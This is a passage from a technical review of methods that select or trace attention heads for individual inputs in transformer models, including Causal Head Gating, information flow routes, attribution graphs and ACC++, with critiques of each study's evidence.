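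| Dataset | Standard model (%) | BudgetFormer (%) | Average budget | Computation saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia (14 topics) | 98.3 | 98.6 | 0.085 | 3% |
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.2 | 0.212 | 3% |
| IMDb | 83.5 | 83.6 | 0.601 | 10% |
| SNLI | 78.4 | 81.1 | 0.364 | 2% |
| Yelp (five ratings) | 58.1 | 61.9 | 0.198 | 20% |

Accuracy holds steady or improves on four of the five datasets. The computational savings are small because the heads account for only part of the computation, especially on short texts. The DBpedia model uses at least 12.5% of its heads, since one head in eight always runs. Faye and colleagues give the figure as 8.5%, but that is the predicted budget.

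The budget rises with difficulty on the three datasets with inputs sorted into simple, hard and very hard. It also varies with the correct label. On SNLI, pairs in which neither sentence settles the other get the largest budgets, and pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first get the smallest. The number of heads therefore carries some information about the class, although the selector never receives the label as an input.

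When Faye and colleagues kept the budgets but chose heads at random, accuracy on SNLI fell to 33.7%, about the level of guessing among three classes. This comparison, which Biju's work lacks, shows that the network depends on its selector's choices. An ordinary Transformer may not be as sensitive, because training this network gradually concentrates the weight on a few heads per input, so the rest may never learn the task.

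In another experiment, Faye and colleagues fixed the budget so that all eight heads ran, and accuracy on Yelp was 7.4%, far below the 20% expected from guessing. They infer that extra heads add noise, but a score that low points to a fault in the set-up or a mismatch between training and testing. The published loss also has a sign error, so as written it favours a few heads early in training and many later, the reverse of what the text describes.

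### Steering the choice in vision models

Vision Transformers cut an image into patches and treat them as tokens. *Interpretability-Guided Soft Pruning of Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (Książek, Suszyński and colleagues, 2026) removes the same heads for every image, but it cites an earlier system, AdaViT, that chooses which patches, heads and blocks to drop for each image.

In *Steering Sparse Autoencoder Latents to Control Dynamic Head Pruning in Vision Transformers*, Lee and Har (2026) try to influence such choices. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the model's final-layer vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. They amplify selected features and observe which heads the pruning method keeps. When they amplified features selected for the class "bowl", head use fell from 0.72 to 0.33, mainly through two heads, and accuracy on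 bowls rose from 76% to 82%.

This small set of heads is a striking result, but it covers only one class and comes from a student abstract. If the test used 50 images per class, as the ImageNet validation set does, the gain amounts to three images. The researchers also chose in advance which class to steer towards, which brings back the problem of label leakage. Amplifying the features of a bowl gives the model stronger evidence of a bowl than the image contains, so fewer heads may be enough. Running only the two main heads on unaltered images of bowls would show whether the model can recognise them without steering.

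### Removing one head per question

*Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025) introduces SPRINT, which uses head selection to get more varied answers to mathematics problems. In best-of-N reasoning, a model produces $N$ candidate answers and a separate procedure picks the best. The candidates usually differ because the model samples its words at random. SPRINT instead removes one head from the model, a different one for each candidate.

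A separate sentence-embedding model and a learned linear map turn the question into a vector $q$. Each head that SPRINT may remove has a learned vector $v_j$. SPRINT removes the head whose vector is closest to $q$ for the first candidate, the next closest for the second, and so on. The main part of its training loss for one question is

$$-\log\frac{\sum_{j\in M^{+}}\exp\left(-\lVert q-v_j\rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\lVert q-v_j\rVert^2\right)}$$

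where $M^{+}$ contains the heads whose removal led to a correct answer. The loss falls as the question's vector moves closer to those heads than to the others. If every removal gives a correct answer, the fraction is 1 and the loss is 0, so easy questions teach SPRINT nothing about which head to remove. A second term pushes apart heads whose removal has similar effects, which makes the candidates more varied.

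The idea came from tests on 500 problems in which Nguyen and colleagues removed one head at a time. Removing a particular head in the first layer reduced accuracy to almost zero in three of the four models. Removing some other heads seemed to help, and removing one of them raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16%. But the researchers picked the best head for each subject using the same problems on which they measured the gain. If each removal changed the outcome on 14 of 70 problems, and was equally likely to help or hurt on each, removing the best of 12 heads would appear to raise accuracy by about nine points by luck alone.

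SPRINT's own test on two sets of mathematics problems is more convincing. SPRINT beat random sampling for nearly every $N$, and also beat a random choice among the heads whose removal had solved the most training problems. The second comparison suggests that matching heads to questions helps, although the more varied candidates could account for part of the gain. A problem counted as solved if any of the $N$ candidate answers was correct, so a real system would still need a way to identify the correct one.

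Unlike a mask in Biju's sense, SPRINT's choice identifies a head that the model may do better without on questions of this kind. SPRINT chooses without reading the model's internal state, so it will tend to remove the same heads for similarly worded questions, even if the full model solves them in different ways.

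## How are heads selected for one prompt in large language models?

A BERT classifier makes one decision per text, while a language model that writes an answer chooses one token after another from a vocabulary of tens of thousands or more. A mask could therefore apply to a single next token or to the whole answer. The language model also usually has more heads. BERT-Base has 144, Llama 3.2-3B has 672 and Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024.

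For a prompt $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, the log-probability of the answer under a mask $g$ is

$$\log P(y\mid x;g)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1};g)$$

Llama 3.2-3B needs 672 gates if one mask covers the whole answer, but 134,400 if each token in a 200-token answer has its own mask. The per-token masks would also affect one another, because each new token uses keys and values that the model computed under earlier masks.

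Preserving a whole generated answer is much harder than preserving a single predicted class. If a mask preserves each token with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, a 200-token answer stays the same only 13% of the time. Once one token changes, the model generates the rest from different text. Researchers can instead feed in the original answer and check each token separately, but this doesn't show what the model would have written with the heads the mask keeps.

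Some tokens can be predicted with every head turned off. The prediction then depends only on the latest token (and, in some models, its position), which may be enough to complete "Los" with "Angeles". The empty set of heads is also sufficient for BERT's default class.

### Causal Head Gating

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, freeze a language model's weights, give each head a gate $G_{\ell,h}$ between 0 and 1, and fit the gates to a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts and answers. This produces one set of gates for a task, not a mask for each prompt. The loss is

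$$\mathcal{L}(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\log P(y\mid x;G)-\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first term is the ordinary next-token loss on the answers. It needs no class labels or matched pairs of prompts, and it works for long answers such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. The second term uses $\sigma^{-1}(G)=\log\frac{G}{1-G}$, which is 0 for a gate of 0.5 and about 2.2 for a gate of 0.9. A positive $\lambda$ pushes gates towards 1 and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0. Nam and colleagues clip this term to keep it weaker than the first.

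A single fit would leave the meaning of a gate unclear. A gate near 1 might belong to a head that the task needs, or to one that has no effect and happened to end up there. Nam and colleagues therefore first fit the gates with $\lambda=0$, then continue from that point in two separate fits. The fit with positive $\lambda$ gives the gates $G^+$, and the fit with negative $\lambda$ gives $G^-$. Comparing the two gives each head a score for three roles:

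| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of removing the head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ | performance falls |
| Interfering | low | low | $1-G^+$ | performance rises |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ | no change |

For example, a head with $G^+=0.95$ and $G^-=0.10$ scores 0.86 for irrelevance, 0.10 for facilitation and 0.05 for interference. "Irrelevant" here means the model can do without the head while others are on. If two heads do the same job, the fit with negative $\lambda$ may close one and keep the other, so the first looks irrelevant and the second looks facilitating.

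Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used tasks in syntax, commonsense questions and mathematics, and repeated each fit with ten random seeds. In the table, a head has a role if its score is at least 0.5. The first two columns of numbers cover all the models, and the last two cover Llama 3.2-3B.

| Task | Facilitating (%) | Irrelevant (%) | Facilitating with every seed (%) | Facilitating with at least one seed (%) |
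|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6 | 63.0 | 1.5 | 67.9 |
| Commonsense | 27.4 | 64.6 | 4.5 | 75.4 |
| Mathematics | 52.6 | 39.0 | 24.6 | 75.1 |

If each run picked 26% of the heads at random, about 95% of heads would be facilitating in at least one of ten runs and almost none in all ten. The syntax runs agree more than random picks would, but one run still doesn't reliably predict which heads will be facilitating in the next. The mathematics runs are more consistent, and about a quarter of the heads are facilitating in every run. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping subnetworks that can each do the task, much as Bhaskar and colleagues found in BERT.

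The scores have nearly the same distribution in all four models, with correlations of at least 0.95, so similar proportions of heads receive high and low scores. The correlations can't show that corresponding heads have the same roles, because most of these models have different numbers of heads.

To test the scores, Nam and colleagues ranked the heads by each score and switched them off in that order, leaving the other gates at their $G^+$ values. They compared this with turning the same heads fully on. Switching off facilitating heads made the correct answers less probable, while switching off irrelevant heads made almost no difference. Switching off interfering heads made the correct answers more probable until none of those heads were left. These results confirm that the scores predict the effect of removing heads within the gated model. The effects could differ in the full model, where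 the interfering heads are on.

A second test used causal mediation analysis, which copies a head's output from a run on one prompt into a run on a slightly different prompt and measures how much the answer changes. On tasks such as finding antonyms and continuing abstract patterns, the heads it identified had significantly higher facilitation scores than the rest. Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score across 10 or 20 fits, because a single fit can settle on a subnetwork that omits an important head.

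A contrastive version of the method keeps performance on one dataset while destroying it on another. Its loss is the loss on the first dataset minus the loss on the second. As printed, both losses contain the same $\lambda$ term, so it cancels out, but the code presumably handles it differently. The paper uses this version to separate two ways of telling a model what to do, by giving ten examples or by giving an instruction with one example.

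They fitted the gates on five word tasks and tested them on a sixth. In one test, they fitted the gates to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples and remove its ability to follow instructions. On the held-out task of forming plurals, accuracy fell only from 98% to 92% with examples, but from 98% to 0% with an instruction. Gates fitted to do the reverse separated the two abilities less well. Accuracy with examples fell to 0%, but accuracy with an instruction also fell, from 98% to 21%.

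The fit didn't use the sixth task, so the gates can't have been tailored to its answers. They must have affected something the model uses across tasks to read examples or instructions. A mask fitted to one prompt has no such held-out data.

### Fitting the gates to one prompt

The loss can be applied to a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of one prompt, although Nam and colleagues don't report such a fit. They fit the gates to the dataset's reference answers. To study how the model produced its own answer, researchers would have to fit the gates to that answer instead, even if it is wrong. If they used the reference answer when the model was wrong, the gates might identify heads that would correct the mistake instead of heads that led to it.

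If the model is already confident, the fit with $\lambda=0$ would barely change the gates, as in Biju's method with plain gradient descent. In the next fit, the negative $\lambda$ would close gates until the answer became noticeably less probable. The number of heads kept would then depend strongly on $\lambda$.

A more serious risk, as with Biju's masks, is that the gates could favour heads that make the answer more probable whatever the prompt. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model answers "Paris". One head might retrieve the capital of the country in the prompt, while another makes "Paris" more probable after any mention of a capital. On this prompt the two heads are equally useful. On a dataset that also includes prompts about Italy and Spain, the second head would often raise the loss, so its gate would tend to close.

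Researchers could reduce this risk by requiring the gated model to answer "Rome" when the prompt mentions Italy. But each added prompt makes the mask less specific to the original prompt, and with enough of them the mask would again describe the task as a whole.

The roles would probably also vary more from seed to seed than they do on a dataset, because far more sets of heads fit one short answer than fit a whole dataset. Nam and colleagues ran three fits for each of ten seeds, so doing the same for one prompt would take 30 fits. They report that fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters, which makes 30 fits practical for one important prompt but not for each of thousands.

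### Tracing contributions in one forward pass

Removing heads one at a time is also slow because, as Kadem and Zheng note, it takes one evaluation per head. For Llama 2-7B, that means 1,024 evaluations per prompt. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid both fitting and removal by running the full model once, saving its internal vectors and tracing back which connections contributed most.

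Their method treats a token's vector after an attention block as a sum of the vector from before the block and what each head brings in from each token position. If $y=z_1+\dots+z_m$, the importance of term $z_j$ is

$$\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k},\qquad p_j=\max\bigl(\lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert z_j-y\rVert_1,\,0\bigr)$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A term is important if it is close to the total. Suppose three heads contribute $(3,2)$, $(2,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, which add up to $(4,2)$. Their distances from the total are 1, 4 and 7, and the total has length 6, so $p$ is 5, 2 and 0. The importances are 0.71, 0.29 and 0.

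The third head scores zero because its contribution opposes the total, and a larger opposing contribution would also score zero. Information flow routes therefore can't identify interfering heads, which Causal Head Gating is designed to find.

The trace starts from the last token's final vector, keeps every incoming connection whose importance exceeds a threshold, and repeats this for the vectors at the other end of those connections. It never uses the predicted token, so it avoids the label leakage that affects Biju's masks. But it measures a connection's importance to the next vector in the chain, not to the prediction, so a connection can supply most of a vector without affecting which token the model chooses.

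Ferrando and Voita tested the method on GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads. One task was indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had used activation patching, which replaces internal values with those from a contrasting prompt, to find the heads GPT-2 uses for this task. Most of the heads on the routes were among those the earlier researchers had found.

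Some other heads were on the routes for nearly every prompt, including the contrasting prompts with three different names. Comparing the two kinds of prompt removed these general-purpose heads from the results. Ferrando and Voita report how often each head appears on a route, but not how many heads the routes for two IOI prompts share. *The Same But Different* (2024) applied both information flow routes and patching to multilingual models, and also found that the routes tend to be larger and contain more generic components than the circuits found by patching.

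Ferrando and Voita's second task showed how much the heads identified as important can depend on the contrasting prompt. The model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. When they changed the first year to one ending in 01, as earlier researchers had done, the same heads remained important, presumably because the model still has to avoid "00". When the first year ended in 00, the heads associated with comparing the years became less important.

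They also ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from the web and recorded how much each head and feed-forward network contributed at each token. In a t-SNE plot, these contributions grouped more clearly by the part of speech of the current token than by that of the next one, and the groups were clearest for function words such as prepositions. If this holds more generally, which heads matter at each token depends more on the current token than on the one the model is about to generate.

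At the first full stop in a text, nearly all heads and feed-forward networks outside the first and last few layers contributed almost nothing. Other heads seem to matter only for particular kinds of text. The most important heads for addition were among the least important on the web sentences, so pruning based on ordinary text would probably remove them.

Tracing routes for the IOI task took about 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for an automated patching method on 50 examples. However, Ferrando and Voita don't test the routes by intervening on the model. They count this as an advantage because other heads can't compensate if nothing has been removed. The routes therefore describe the unaltered model, but they don't show whether it would have answered differently without the heads on a route.

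### Following features instead of heads

A single head can do different jobs on different prompts, so knowing that it is active may not reveal much. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trace features instead of heads. A feature is a learned unit that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as the word "digital" or the intention to name a sport. The researchers train a separate network to reproduce the output of a model's feed-forward networks using a few active features at a time.

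In an 18-layer model, the researchers replaced the feed-forward networks with this substitute, which had 10 million features. The most probable next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, they add correction terms that make the substitute's internal values and output match the original exactly, and they fix all attention patterns at their values from the original run. Features then affect each other linearly, and the researchers can draw an attribution graph with features as nodes and their direct effects as edges. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph accounts for by about 20%.

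Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs by changing features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Changes in the substitute and the original had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged over subsequent layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of influence than for long ones.

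In this form, the graphs give little information about heads. An edge between features at different positions combines what all the heads carry between those positions, and because attention is fixed, the graph can't show why a head attended where it did. One example prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not how the model selected that word to copy.

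Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing information. For an edge from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ in the next layer, head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\,a_t\,\bigl(v_t^{\top}O_hV_hv_s\bigr)\,A_h(s,t)$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the strengths of the two features, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their directions. The matrices $V_h$ and $O_h$ determine what the head copies, and $A_h(s,t)$ is the head's attention weight between the two positions. Kamath and colleagues call this contribution the head loading. They also split each head's pre-softmax attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the attending position and one at the attended position.

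For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, some of the heads that carry "Sally" forward respond to a feature that marks a word as the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings and reduced only this feature's effect on where those heads attended. The model then predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally". This is direct evidence that the full model relied on the feature to guide attention, but it doesn't establish that every chosen head was necessary.

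These experiments required intervening on about 3% to 10% of the heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the other heads' attention was kept fixed, possibly because later heads otherwise start attending to "Sally" to compensate. The roles assigned to heads apply only to the prompt studied.

These graphs come from individual case studies, so they don't show how much circuits generally vary within a task. One result suggests that the features can vary a lot. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. The heads may be more consistent, since many features can pass through the same head. Researchers can make such graphs for open-weights models with the tools announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

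### Different signals through the same heads

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) measure variation between prompts more directly. Their method, ACC++, also uses one forward pass but needs no substitute network. For each head it follows, ACC++ looks for the earlier parts of the model that caused the head to attend to a particular token.

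If a head at position $d$ attends to position $s$, its score before softmax depends on the two token vectors and a fixed matrix $\Omega$, which combines the head's query and key matrices. A singular value decomposition splits $\Omega$ into pairs of directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ with strengths $\sigma_k$:

$$x_d^{\top}\Omega x_s=\sum_k (x_d^{\top}u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top}x_s)$$

Each token vector is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of earlier heads and feed-forward networks. A candidate signal is the part of one term in this sum that lies along one direction. ACC++ ranks the signals by their effect on the attention weight and subtracts them, strongest first, until the weight falls below a threshold.

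Suppose a head can attend to only two tokens, "Mary" and "John", and the score for "Mary" is higher by 2. Softmax then gives "Mary" a weight of 0.88. If three signals contribute 1.5, 0.8 and −0.3 to the difference, removing the first lowers the weight to 0.62, and also removing the second lowers it to 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, ACC++ keeps these two signals. It then applies the same procedure to the heads that produced them.

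This calculation includes the competition between tokens. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their own scores don't directly explain that competition, because they analyse attention before softmax.

On IOI prompts, the circuits in GPT-2 Small had 85 nodes and 154 edges on average, compared with 205 and 639 for an earlier version of the method. The nodes include feed-forward networks and embeddings as well as heads. A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a statistical test checked whether the description fitted texts with a strong signal better than random texts. The descriptions passed this test for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

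The circuits for different IOI prompts formed distinct groups. In GPT-2 the groups depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia on smaller changes in wording. Heads received different signals in different groups, which suggests that a model can identify the right name in several ways. When Franco and colleagues gave the models the same task in four languages, the circuits reused many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language.

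Two prompts can have identical masks over heads even though the model handles them differently. For example, a head may be on for both an English and a French prompt while different information guides its attention in each case, and no mask over heads would show this difference.

The threshold test concerns only where a head attends, and a change in attention doesn't always change the answer. Franco and colleagues also removed some of the selected signals while the model performed the IOI task. This often measurably changed performance, even though the model's internal vectors barely changed (their cosine similarity to the originals stayed near 0.99). The result supports the selection on this task, but it doesn't show that a whole circuit is enough to produce the answer.

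### Cost, detail and evidence

| Method | What it selects | Computation per prompt | Test by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biju's mask (BERT) | heads | ten fitting steps | runs the model with only these heads |
| Causal Head Gating, if fitted to one prompt | heads, in three roles | three fits per seed | removes heads from the gated model |
| Information flow routes | connections between token positions | one forward pass and a trace | none |
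| Attribution graphs with head loadings | features and the heads that connect them | one graph, after training the features | changes features in the original model |
| ACC++ | signals between components | one forward pass and a trace | removes signals on the IOI task |

Tracing takes less computation than fitting gates, except that attribution graphs first require training the features, which takes a lot of computation. Tracing is also more detailed, because it shows which tokens a head connected, while a mask only switches the head on or off for the whole text. ACC++ and the extended attribution graphs also show what caused the head to attend to those tokens.

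The traces also start with an advantage as evidence about the full model. Information flow routes and ACC++ use values from an ordinary run, so unlike fitted masks, they can't select a head for something it does only after other heads have been removed. Attribution graphs fall between traces and masks, because their features come from a substitute model that may work differently from the original.

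An advantage of Biju's mask is that the retained heads are sufficient by construction, which a trace does not guarantee. Researchers could test whether the heads on an information flow route are sufficient, and also remove them from the full model to see whether it depends on them. For a single next token, both tests would take only a few extra forward passes.
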